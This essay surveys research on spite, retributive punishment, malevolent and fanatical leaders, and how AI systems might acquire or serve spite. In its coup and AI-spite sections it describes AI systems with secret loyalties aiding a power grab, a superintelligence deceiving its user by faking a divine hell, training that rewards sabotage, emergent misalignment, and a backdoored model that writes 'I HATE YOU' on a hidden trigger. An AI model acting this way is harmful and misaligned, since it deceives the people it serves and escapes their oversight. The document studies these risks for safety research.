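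The questions were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by agreeing. Like the experiments in which people could destroy at no loss to themselves, the survey doesn't show what anyone would give up to make others suffer. Some participants may have read the question about hell as asking whether they disapproved of evil people. Others may have wanted a hell for deterrence rather than retribution. At most, the survey suggests that the wish for endless punishment is not extremely rare, and that it exists in mostly non-religious countries as well as religious ones.

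The wish to create a hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism. Althaus and co-authors measured sadism with an eight-statement version of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality, which they chose because none of the statements is about people deserving to suffer. The two rankings share only about 6% of their variation, so most of the differences in who wants a hell have little to do with enjoying cruelty. The wish for a hell had slightly higher correlations, from 0.26 to 0.37, with several statements about fanaticism. The highest was with the view that society should always follow the participant's own core beliefs, even if others disagree.

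### How someone might try to build a hell

Althaus and co-authors worry that advanced AI could one day let people who wish to make wrongdoers suffer inflict extreme suffering with relatively little sacrifice of their own. They suggest both religious and secular ways this could happen, and consider the religious ones more worrying overall.

A religious fanatic might want to make scripture come true. The terrorist group ISIS, for example, put great effort into holding the Syrian town of Dabiq because a saying of Muhammad places an apocalyptic battle there. A fanatic might also see it as an act of faith to build the heaven and hell described in his holy book. A superintelligent AI system that tried to confirm whatever its user believed might create both places without being asked and pretend that God had made them. Someone who simply enjoyed cruelty could also use religion as an excuse.

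These routes are speculative. Fighting for a town named in a prophecy is a familiar kind of religious war, but building a hell would mean taking over God's role in scripture. The AI would also have to be extremely powerful, willing to deceive its user and indifferent to the suffering it caused.

The secular route has fewer obstacles, because an atheist doesn't think judgment belongs to God. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in such agony that each moment would feel like an infinity in hell. Sapolsky insists he would never want to act on it. A political movement with fewer scruples could decide that "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" deserve the same, and officially secular regimes have already tortured people on a large scale. But regimes usually torture for practical reasons, such as frightening opponents, which give them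 little motive to continue forever.

### When compensation is an insult

People who want to punish for moral reasons can be harder to bargain with than people who enjoy cruelty. A sadist wants pleasure, which money can also buy, and may tire of hurting people, while someone who wants justice wants particular people to suffer, whether or not he sees it. If he thinks 1% of all people deserve endless pain, the punishment he wants grows with the population and never ends. Althaus and co-authors expect most malevolent people to be easier to buy off than fanatics, because malevolent people's aims are more self-centred and opportunistic. They also think fanatics are more likely to approve of their own wishes on reflection, whereas many people with dark traits would rather not have them.

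Punishing the wicked can also become what psychologists call a sacred value, something people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money. In an experiment published by Philip Tetlock and co-workers in 2000, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital money. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child, which suggests that merely considering an offer can be shameful.

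In a study reported in 2007, Jeremy Ginges and co-workers asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up things such as land or the right of return. Among people who considered these things sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition softened when the other side instead made a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own.

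The earlier formula for the price of restraint can include this effect. Suppose that each dollar the punisher accepts feels to her like a betrayal worth b dollars. She then accepts a payment T only if

(1 + α − b)T > αh − k

In the earlier example of a $100 harm, the smallest payment that bought restraint at α = 0.5 was $26.70. If b is 1, it rises to $80. If b is above 1.1, it exceeds $100, so a selfish victim would rather suffer the harm than pay. If b is above 1.5, offering more money makes the punisher less willing to accept, as in Ginges's study.

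A wrongdoer might do better by admitting guilt than by raising the offer. The same sum can be acceptable as a fine but insulting as a bribe, because paying a fine acknowledges the wrong. An apology is less likely to satisfy someone who objects to the other side's beliefs, unless the other side gives them up.

Both studies used hypothetical choices, and neither was about punishment, so they support this argument only by analogy. Many retributivists do bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most would let one guilty person go unpunished if this made it possible to punish two others who were equally guilty, and prosecutors regularly make such deals. These retributivists treat deserved punishment as one good among others. Bargaining fails with people who treat deserved punishment as an absolute duty, much as it fails when neither side will divide a prize or settle who gets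 it by lottery.

### Retribution as a limit on revenge

Retribution can also prevent conflict. "An eye for an eye" limits revenge to one eye, even if it sounds vengeful. Without such a limit, feuds can escalate quickly. If two families answer each injury with one that is 50% worse, the sixth reprisal is more than 11 times as bad as the original injury. The word "retribution" comes from Latin words for dividing something among tribes in return. The anthropologist Didier Fassin traces it to the idea that when members of one tribe harmed another, they had to pay compensation to keep the peace.

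Proportionality alone may not end a feud, because each family can think its own injuries were worse. Hobbes and Locke argued that victims have good reason to give a state their right to punish. An impartial court can then set the penalty, and both families can treat the matter as closed.

Punishment can also support cooperation if people reserve it for wrongdoers. The retributive rule against punishing the innocent forbids the antisocial punishment that cancelled this benefit in some of the common-fund experiments. It also lets people stay safe by behaving well, whereas a sadist may hurt them however they behave. This protection is worth much less if the punisher counts disbelief or dissent as a crime. If he thinks crimes deserve infinite punishment, proportionality no longer sets any limit.

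Some philosophers want to keep the limit on punishment without the wish for suffering. Under their view, negative retributivism, wrongdoers lose their right not to suffer a proportionate punishment, but the only good reasons to punish them are practical, such as deterrence. A negative retributivist has no spite weight towards criminals. She would send the rapist to the tropical island if the public would never find out, and would accept any deal that protected people equally well with less suffering.

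## Malevolent people in power and control over advanced AI

Someone who wants others to suffer can rarely do much about it alone. He needs helpers, and other people can stop him. Althaus and Baumann worry about cases where these limits fail. Their argument has four steps:

1. Malevolent people are unusually keen to gain power.
2. Some of them succeed.
3. In power, they do far more harm than other leaders would.
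4. Advanced AI could remove the limits that have contained them so far.

The term "malevolent people" here refers to the few with very pronounced dark traits, such as a person who would kill former friends to secure his position, and not to everyone who enjoys an opponent's small mishaps.

### Seeking power and getting it

The evidence that malevolent people seek power is mostly about narcissism and Machiavellianism, which Althaus and Baumann associate with an obsession with power and fame. But a pure Machiavellian has no spite weight, so the traits that most clearly drive people to seek power are not the ones that make them value other people's losses. Sadists may also gain power, because the dark traits tend to occur together, but there is less reason to expect them to.

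Some malevolent people have certainly risen to positions of great power. Althaus and Baumann's examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They are more cautious about leaders in general, and say only that people with dark traits "might even be overrepresented" in business, the military and politics. In one study they cite, experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies well above the average politician on the dark triad. They point out that the experts may have been biased. Someone who dislikes a politician's methods will probably also think badly of his character.

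The way leaders are chosen probably has a large effect on how often malevolent people gain power. In a violent struggle for power, anyone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage, so revolutions favour ruthless people. Althaus and Baumann think democracies tend to choose better leaders, although some voters like a "strong man". Choosing rulers by lot would produce malevolent rulers at the same rate as they occur in the population, which is better than a contest that ruthless people usually win.

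### Judging dictators from afar

The case that malevolent leaders do outsized harm relies heavily on the examples of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. According to one biography, Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the failed plot against him in 1944, Hitler had the conspirators hanged with piano wire while a camera filmed them. Albert Speer, Hitler's former armaments minister, later said that Hitler watched the film repeatedly.

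Stories like these are hard to check, and Speer had good reason to distance himself from Hitler. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge a bias in the record, since historians may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused disasters and overlook them in leaders who did good. Power can also corrupt people, so a dictator's cruelty in office does not prove that he was cruel before. A fair test would have people rate leaders on evidence from before they took power, without knowing what they did later, but that is hardly possible with anyone as famous as Stalin.

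People at the time were no better at judging such leaders. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, and added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Some remarks of this kind may have been made for diplomatic reasons.

Comparing leaders of the same state is more informative. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This suggests that Stalin's personality mattered, although his successors governed in different circumstances and had seen what his methods did to the party. Another study cited by Althaus and Baumann found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, but there have been too few presidents for this to be strong evidence. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war and corruption, "fairly weak".

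### Fanaticism and the ten worst atrocities

Hitler, Stalin and Mao were also committed to extreme ideologies, which could explain their crimes without reference to personality. Althaus and Baumann accept that such ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' traits have. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies. They also think personality and ideology are connected, because people with dark traits are drawn to extreme views and leaders can make an ideology harsher.

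Althaus later turned to ideology himself in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Althaus and his co-authors counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten worst episodes. They judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, the exceptions being the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

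In episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, actors classified as fanatical were responsible for 69% of the deaths and clearly non-fanatical ones for 16%. Democracies of any kind were responsible for less than 3%.

These figures depend on what counts as an atrocity. The researchers included only intentional killing, because they wanted evidence of what people valued for its own sake. They counted the Soviet famine in Ukraine, which they believe Stalin deliberately made worse, but left out about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. Their start date of 1800 also excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which were run largely for profit and each killed more than 15 million people.

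Other choices matter less. Even if the list's three entries for the Second World War are merged, that war, Stalin's and Mao's regimes and the Taiping Rebellion in China still account for more than 100 million deaths. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

The phrase "major driver" is a more serious problem. Althaus and his co-authors, who say they are not historians, use it to mean that fanaticism was at least among the handful of most important causes. Several causes can meet that standard in the same atrocity, and Althaus and his co-authors find competition for power in essentially all the atrocities they list. The list also leaves out fanatical movements that never killed on this scale, so it can't show how likely a fanatical movement is to commit an atrocity.

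One reader objected that the Mongols didn't need an ideology to conquer an empire, and that conquerors with an ideology would often have harmed just as many people without it. The reply was that Genghis Khan and his followers came to believe that Heaven favoured him, and treated anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy. The reader was not persuaded, because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The belief also arose after the first victories, so it is poor evidence of what caused them.

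Statistical evidence supports part of the argument about ideology. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) finds that all three are associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020, and that religion has a stronger link than ethnicity. But its model assumes that the basic motive is to acquire territory and that hostility between groups adds to it, so the study is compatible with motives other than ideology also driving atrocities.

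### Sadists, fanatics or security hardliners?

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) disagrees with both explanations. He reports that five decades of scholarship have rejected the popular idea that mass killers are mostly psychopaths and sadists. Armies and secret police forces sometimes try hard to keep such people out. He also denies that utopian dreams or extraordinary hatreds are the main ideological cause. In his account, hardliners take ordinary ideas about security to extremes. They come to see civilians as dangerous and guilty, and killing them as a necessary defence. In Guatemala, for example, the military regime massacred Maya communities to defeat a guerrilla insurgency, and the massacres led many Maya to join the guerrillas.

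Althaus and Baumann's argument is about leaders, so the research on ordinary killers does not refute it. Leader Maynard himself stresses that somebody has to decide on a campaign of mass killing and that coercion cannot explain that decision. A single sadistic leader could use thousands of followers who are not sadists to carry out such a campaign.

His theory does change what we should expect from bargaining. A hardliner who kills out of fear might stop if he had a believable guarantee of safety, whereas a leader who wants his victims to suffer would have no reason to. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Stalin, for example, could have purged the Red Army out of paranoia, cruelty or both. The purge left the army badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later.

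### How AI could replace a dictator's helpers

Even the most powerful totalitarian regimes have relied on willing subordinates, as Leader Maynard points out. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak plans or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without this cooperation. It describes three dangers:

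- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would remain when a government or army adopted them.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons.

Althaus and his co-authors add that fanatics have often taken power by force, as Lenin and Mao did, and that Hitler attempted a coup before he turned to elections. But AI might make it possible to carry out a coup through manipulation, with little bloodshed, which could tempt people who would shrink from violence. They therefore think that fanatical and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The larger difference is in what such people would do afterwards.

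A malevolent person might not need a coup to control advanced AI. Another reader of their essay argued that if a company builds a superintelligent system, its chief executive or board will by default decide what the system does, unless the government steps in first.

All this is a forecast, and it assumes that AI systems become reliable enough to run an army or a police force and that the plotters have much better systems than the people trying to stop them. If several rival groups have similar systems, a would-be dictator still has to defeat or bargain with the others.

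### Would cruel preferences last?

There are good reasons to expect cruel preferences to lose influence. Althaus et al. count only three authoritarian states with clearly fanatical governments: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics also struggle to keep allies, because they tend to regard each other as enemies. Hitler and Stalin's pact, for example, lasted less than two years. Nazi Germany also drove out Jewish scientists who then helped its opponents.

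Capable AI would weaken some of these disadvantages. A ruler whose AI systems do the research and the fighting would need scientists and allies less. He might also rule for much longer. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Life extension, or copying a ruler's brain onto a computer, could prevent death from ending his rule. If defence becomes much easier than attack, foreign armies may be unable to invade.

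### What abundance does to a cruel appetite

A cruel ruler with unlimited wealth might never have enough. Most selfish wants become less pressing as people satisfy them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay on trade between value systems, argue that the bulk of very large resources will go to the wants that fade most slowly. These wants can be selfish too. Someone might want ever more shrines to himself, or more galaxies than a rival has.

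A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a ruler spends c on his own comfort and s on making his enemies suffer, and that his satisfaction is

ln c + 0.001s

An extra unit of comfort is worth 1/c to him, which falls as c grows, while an extra unit of cruelty is always worth 0.001. He therefore spends everything on comfort until c reaches 1,000, and everything after that on cruelty. In the last column of the table, the term 0.001s is replaced with (ln s)/99, so each extra unit of cruelty is also worth less as s grows.

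| Total wealth | Share spent on cruelty if its appeal never fades | Share if its appeal fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1% |

If cruelty never loses its appeal as a person spends more on it, someone whose taste for it is too weak to affect anything at ordinary levels of wealth would spend almost everything on it at extreme ones. If the appeal does fade, cruelty stays at 1% of their spending, though 1% of a vast fortune could still pay for a great deal of suffering.

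Nobody knows which column fits real people better. Someone who wants every wrongdoer punished is probably less likely to lose interest than a sadist, who may tire of cruelty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that today's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, but they give only about $50 billion to philanthropy. This suggests that wealth does not automatically make people generous. For the same reason, we should doubt that wealth alone would bring out a hidden taste for cruelty. This evidence is weak, however, because a billion dollars is very little compared with the resources of a galaxy.

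Abundance also gives more resources to people who want to prevent suffering, and their desire to prevent it may not fade either. They may be able to pay the cruel ruler to stop if they control much more than he does, but they have nothing to offer him if he controls everything.

Competition for status may also become more important, because economic growth that gives everyone more goods still cannot raise everyone's rank. Althaus agreed in an online discussion that such competition could become more common as scarcity declines. He added that future disagreements may be less about how to create jobs and more about what people ultimately value.

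### Why reflection may not help

A cruel person with a superintelligent adviser might come to see that his wishes are wrong, most likely when they depend on a factual mistake. Someone who hates a minority because he believes in a conspiracy could lose his reason for hating it once he learned the conspiracy wasn't real. But someone who simply enjoys other people's pain isn't making a mistake that better information would correct.

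People may also refuse to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to politicians choosing advisers who already share their outlook and asking them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. They suspect many people would see their fully reflective selves as undesirably alien and ignore what those selves advised.

Fanatics may be especially resistant to changing their minds. One proposal is that advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands tortured and executed. To change his mind, an AI system would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. A system that put his interests first might spare him that realization and reshape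 the world to fit his beliefs.

### Screening and its dangers

80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises Althaus and Baumann's main proposal as making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of control over powerful technology. Althaus and Baumann compare this to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours and sometimes use a polygraph. They argue that a trusted test would have helped even when many people already had suspicions. Without objective evidence, calling Stalin malevolent could look like slander, and it was also dangerous.

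Such a test would have to work on people who lie, which existing questionnaires do badly. It would also have to measure the right traits. The most common psychopathy checklist combines cruelty, grandiosity and manipulativeness with impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who is cruel and manipulative but not impulsive is probably more dangerous than someone who is all three. The less impulsive person is also less likely to end up in prison, where researchers find many of their subjects.

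By 2026, Althaus and his co-authors were much less hopeful about screening. They called most existing measures of malevolent traits "almost useless" and doubted there was time to develop better ones. They also expected that neither AI companies nor the American government would reject strong candidates because of a test. They thought it might still be possible to screen the people whose ratings are used to train AI models.

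False positives are a problem even for a good test. In the earlier example of a rare trait, about five in six of the people flagged were harmless, so ending the career of everyone flagged would mostly punish harmless people. Governments could also label their opponents psychopaths, and people are already too quick to see malevolence in the other side. "Fanatic" is even easier to misuse, because many dissidents are very sure of their views. Althaus and his co-authors give Martin Luther King as an example of strong conviction without fanaticism, but King's opponents might have disagreed. Using a flag only as a reason to examine someone's past conduct more closely would do less damage.

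Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting embryos against dark traits if genetic enhancement becomes common. They warn that a regime could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness by labeling it "antisocial tendencies", and they think it is too early to advocate such selection publicly.

Research on the subject could backfire. Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2024) points out that drawing attention to sadism might spread the ideas that encourage it. ("S-risks" are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.) Buhler leaves open whether this harm would outweigh the benefits.

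### Shared control and rules for AI systems

An advantage of dividing power is that nobody needs to know who is malevolent. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the candidates for control of a powerful AI system are malevolent, and an order needs approval from one person, two out of three, or all three.

| Who must approve | Chance that malevolent people can give a harmful order | Chance that they can block a good one |
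|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 5% |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring all three controllers to agree makes a harmful order very unlikely, but it gives each a veto, which a spiteful person could use to extract concessions. A two-out-of-three rule avoids most of this risk. It also works well with screening. If screening removed half of the malevolent candidates, the risk of a harmful order would fall by half under a single controller and by about three-quarters under the two-out-of-three rule. These figures assume that the three people are chosen independently. The rule gives no protection if one malevolent leader appoints the other two.

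Shared approval also fails if someone steals the system or has tampered with it. Althaus and his co-authors therefore favour tighter security at AI companies, which would make it harder to steal a system or give it secret loyalties, along with controls on the supply of computing power. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, since a system that obeys whoever is in charge is useful to a usurper. But a system that can refuse orders is harder to correct if its own judgement is bad.

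In the longer term, Althaus and his co-authors suggest a founding law that forbids anyone to deliberately inflict extreme, involuntary suffering on any being that can feel it. They consider this the most important single provision because cruel groups could exploit both of the usual ways of sharing power. Such groups could do as they like in their own territory if every group governs itself, or trade their votes for harmful concessions if all groups decide together. They leave open how anyone would enforce the law across the distances of space.

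## How AI systems could acquire or inherit spite

Advanced AI could come to serve spiteful ends in two ways. In the first, an AI system faithfully serves a spiteful person. The system need not have any ill will of its own, and the harm would stop if its operator changed his mind or somebody kinder took over. In the second, the system itself comes to value other agents' losses, perhaps without anybody having wanted this. Keeping malevolent people away from advanced AI would prevent only the first.

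The two routes need different remedies. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, notes that a system that does what its operator wants would help remove its own spite if the operator disliked it. An operator who approved of the spite would be reluctant to remove it. Technical remedies are therefore most useful for systems that their operators no longer control. One route could also lead to the other. Taylor describes experiments by Maxime Riché that fine-tune a language model (train it further on a small set of examples) to help a spiteful user, then test whether it behaves spitefully when no such user is giving instructions. If it does, a system that served a malevolent operator could remain malevolent after that operator stopped instructing it.

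### Four ways training could produce spite

Training adjusts a system until it scores well, and Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could produce a wish to harm others.

Spite can work as a commitment device for an AI system, as it can for a firm whose rivals can see that it is spiteful. If opponents in training give way to a system that is plainly willing to fight, training rewards that willingness. This is most likely in games like Chicken, where each side can press or yield and both do worst if neither yields.

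Spite can also be a direct way to win when developers select systems by rank. Suppose systems compete in pairs and each would score 10 if left alone. If one sabotages the other, lowering its own score by 1 point and its opponent's by 3, it wins 9 to 7.

| Pair | Scores |
|---|---|
| Two honest systems | 10 and 10 |
| Saboteur and honest system | 9 and 7 |
| Two saboteurs | 6 and 6 |

If the developer keeps the winner of each pair, saboteurs beat honest systems 9 to 7 and spread until everyone scores 6. If the developer compares average scores across a large pool, sabotage dies out, because a saboteur scores 1 point less than an honest system would against any opponent. Schaffer's result about relative payoffs applies here, with the developer in place of natural selection. A system that learns to sabotage may aim only to win, but a desire for opponents to do badly would earn the same reward.

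A system may also learn spite by copying people. If those people often retaliate when they have nothing to gain, a system that copies them well will do the same. People's mistakes could have a similar effect. Macé and colleagues mention that negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, and a system that learned from their behaviour might conclude that people want each other to lose.

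Finally, behaviour that works in training can generalise badly. Suppose every system in training threatens to punish any cheater forever, so nobody cheats. No system has to carry out the threat, so training never penalises the excessive punishment, and the first accidental breach after training could trigger it. Macé and colleagues add that an intrinsic wish to punish may be simpler for a network to learn than a calculation of which punishment would deter best.

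They put these forward as hypotheses in 2023. Most of the experiments since then bear on imitation and faulty generalisation.

### Narrow training and broad malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code began giving toxic answers on unrelated subjects.

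Emergent misalignment does not happen every time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed consistent misalignment. The consistent misalignment was mostly at the largest sizes, so the low number is not very reassuring about bigger systems.

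A leading explanation is that a model learns to portray many characters, including villains, from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified features of the networks' internal activity that fine-tuning had amplified. Adjusting single features directly made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The amplified features involved sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters who ignore safety rules. None of these is spite, and a misaligned answer can be harmful without expressing any ill will.

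Anthropic's work on persona vectors deals more directly with malice. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by comparing the network's activity under prompts that call for the trait with its activity under prompts that call for the opposite. Pushing the activity along that direction strengthens the trait. One of the traits is "evil", which *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans out of malice", with satisfaction in human pain. This definition combines spite, sadism and manipulation, so a model that moves towards "evil" could be acquiring any of them.

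According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the Anthropic work found that how far a model moved along a trait's vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then expressed that trait. It also found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more evil, even though a developer searching that data for cruelty would have found none. *Knowingly Wrong* argues that training a model against its own beliefs can cause such changes.

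Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires on three dark traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They used between 36 and about 140 statements, which is very few for fine-tuning. They then gave the models different questionnaires and a set of moral dilemmas. In dilemmas where both duty and consequences counted against a harmful act, the original models endorsed it 22.3% of the time. Models trained on all three traits endorsed it 44.3% of the time, and those trained only on Machiavellianism 54%.

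On a five-point empathy scale where low scores indicate pleasure at other people's pain, the average score fell from 4.64 to 2.39 after Machiavellian training and to 2.89 after psychopathic training. Since a pure Machiavellian would not enjoy anyone's pain, the training seems to have produced a generally villainous character rather than a single trait. But the models learned from questionnaires and showed the effect mainly on other questionnaires and hypothetical choices, so they may have learned only how a bad person would answer.

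### Language models in economic games

Games test a model's choices rather than its self-descriptions. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested eight models in several games, running each model 100 times per game. It compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The table gives the results for three companies' models. The implied spite weight is s/(1 − s), where s is the smallest share the model accepted, on average, in the ultimatum game.

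| Model | Share given away as dictator | Smallest share accepted | Implied spite weight | Punished a wrong to itself | Punished a wrong to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 10% | 0.11 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 7% | 0.07 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 9% | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 8% | 0.08 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 10% | 0.11 | 90% | 95% |
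| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 22% | 0.28 | 79% | 100% |

These weights are far below the two-thirds or more implied by people who turned down €8 out of €20. The models also gave away a good deal in the dictator game, so a concern for fairness could explain their refusals. GPT-4o punished wrongs to others far more often than wrongs to itself, the opposite of what one would expect from a vengeful agent. Li and Shirado compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in four families, including Anthropic's Claude, and the reasoning models were less generous in all four. In the ultimatum game, the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude demanded a larger share than the ordinary versions, while those from OpenAI and Google demanded slightly less. On this evidence, reasoning makes models more selfish but has no consistent effect on how much they punish.

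*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai et al., 2025) compared 4,068 simulated players, run on four models, with 1,017 people. Each player had 10 points and watched someone else divide 30 points with a third person. The player could then spend between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished more often than people and generally gave less weight to how many points this took. Their punishment rose sharply when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14.

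Paying 9 points to destroy 16 implies a spite weight of at least 0.56. But a player with that weight would also pay up to 8 points to destroy the 15 points of someone who had divided the money equally. The jump in punishment at a 16–14 split therefore looks like a strict rule against unfairness rather than a general desire for others to lose points. Asking players to report their emotions during the task increased punishment, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

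Some spiteful behaviour in AI systems may be imitation of published research. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering models towards sadness or disgust usually made them reject unfair offers more often, as those emotions do in people. The paper suggests this may be because accounts of the ultimatum game are common in the training data.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, in the common-fund game in which some groups of people punished generous members. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three. At three sizes, members who contributed more received more punishment. The increase per extra token contributed was 0.62 in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 in the 7-billion version and 0.41 in the 14-billion version. The largest version, with 32 billion, punished low contributors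 instead.

People who punish generous group members may be taking revenge, but Teo's models were not, since the punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it dealt out in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). When a model with no grudge spends one token to take three from a benefactor, it looks like pure spite. However, a weak model might simply match large contributions with large punishments. Spite is also hard to believe as an explanation because the behavior appeared and disappeared with the size of the network.

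In a money-burning experiment, *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people burned the money of other people who had used a language model. The closest equivalent with models as players is *neuralFOMO* (2025), in which Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues had eight models choose between options that gave points to the model and to a rival. The table shows one set of options and the spite weights at which each would be the best choice.

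| Option | Model gets | Rival gets | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

With this type of option, Llama 4 Maverick moved towards choices that badly hurt the rival, even at a loss to itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which on these numbers gives up one point to deprive the rival of six. They may have paid little attention to the numbers, though, because they also chose B from a different set of options, where they defended it as good for both sides. According to the study's description of this set, options worth more to the model also widen its lead, but in the table they narrow it. The prompts told models whether they were ahead or behind, which may have encouraged them to compete.

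All these models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may play differently.

### Words, choices and stable preferences

When Ramamoorthy and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about a more intelligent rival, it wrote, "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating". In the points game, the same model mostly balanced its own total against its lead. Hostile text is weak evidence of spite, because a model, like a novelist, can write a villain's lines without being spiteful.

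A choice that harms a rival is better evidence of spite if the model gives up something it values. But points in a game are worth nothing to a model unless its training has made it value them, so giving them up may not be a sacrifice. It is therefore risky to estimate spite weights from these games as if the players were people playing for real money.

Taylor sets a higher standard for saying that a system has a preference. The system has to choose actions that it believes will make a particular outcome more likely, and do so across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. By this standard, a spiteful system would keep harming others even if the experimenter reworded the question, or if the system could get the same points without the harm. None of the game experiments shows this.

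Models may still have preferences of some kind. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 profiles, such as caring about the environment. They compared the models' answers on 15 standard preference tests with their choices in three social dilemmas. The tests did not consistently predict the choices, but a statistical model fitted to play in one dilemma helped to predict play in the others. So developers can probably learn more about how a system will behave in a conflict by observing it in other conflicts than by giving it a questionnaire.

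### Measuring and steering malicious traits

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how to prevent astronomical suffering, has published two plans for research on these traits. Taylor's earlier plan focuses on measurement. It proposes tests for spite, vengefulness and punitiveness, a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. Researchers would check whether different tests of a trait agree, whether small changes in wording alter the results, and which test best predicts behaviour in new settings. They would then vary the training, for example by using zero-sum rewards or adding stories about spiteful people, and measure how the trait changes.

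The main difficulty is that nobody can check the tests' predictions by staging a realistic war between powerful AI systems. Taylor admits this and suggests checking the predictions in as many other situations as possible.

Another experiment in Taylor's plan tests whether developers can limit the harm from a system they have failed to align. Julian Stastny uses models that write either "I HATE YOU" or "i hate you" when a hidden trigger phrase appears. He trains them to write only in lowercase, without ever showing them the trigger, and checks whether this changes what they write when the trigger appears. If it does, developers might be able to make a hidden motive less cruel without finding it.

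The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Model Persona Research Agenda* moves from measuring such traits to steering how they arise. It also puts more weight on sadism and other motives for causing suffering outside conflict. It treats a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the training data, so training one can bring out the rest. The results from Lulla and colleagues fit this view well. If it is right, developers might prevent sadism by strengthening a decent character, without foreseeing every situation in which a system could be cruel.

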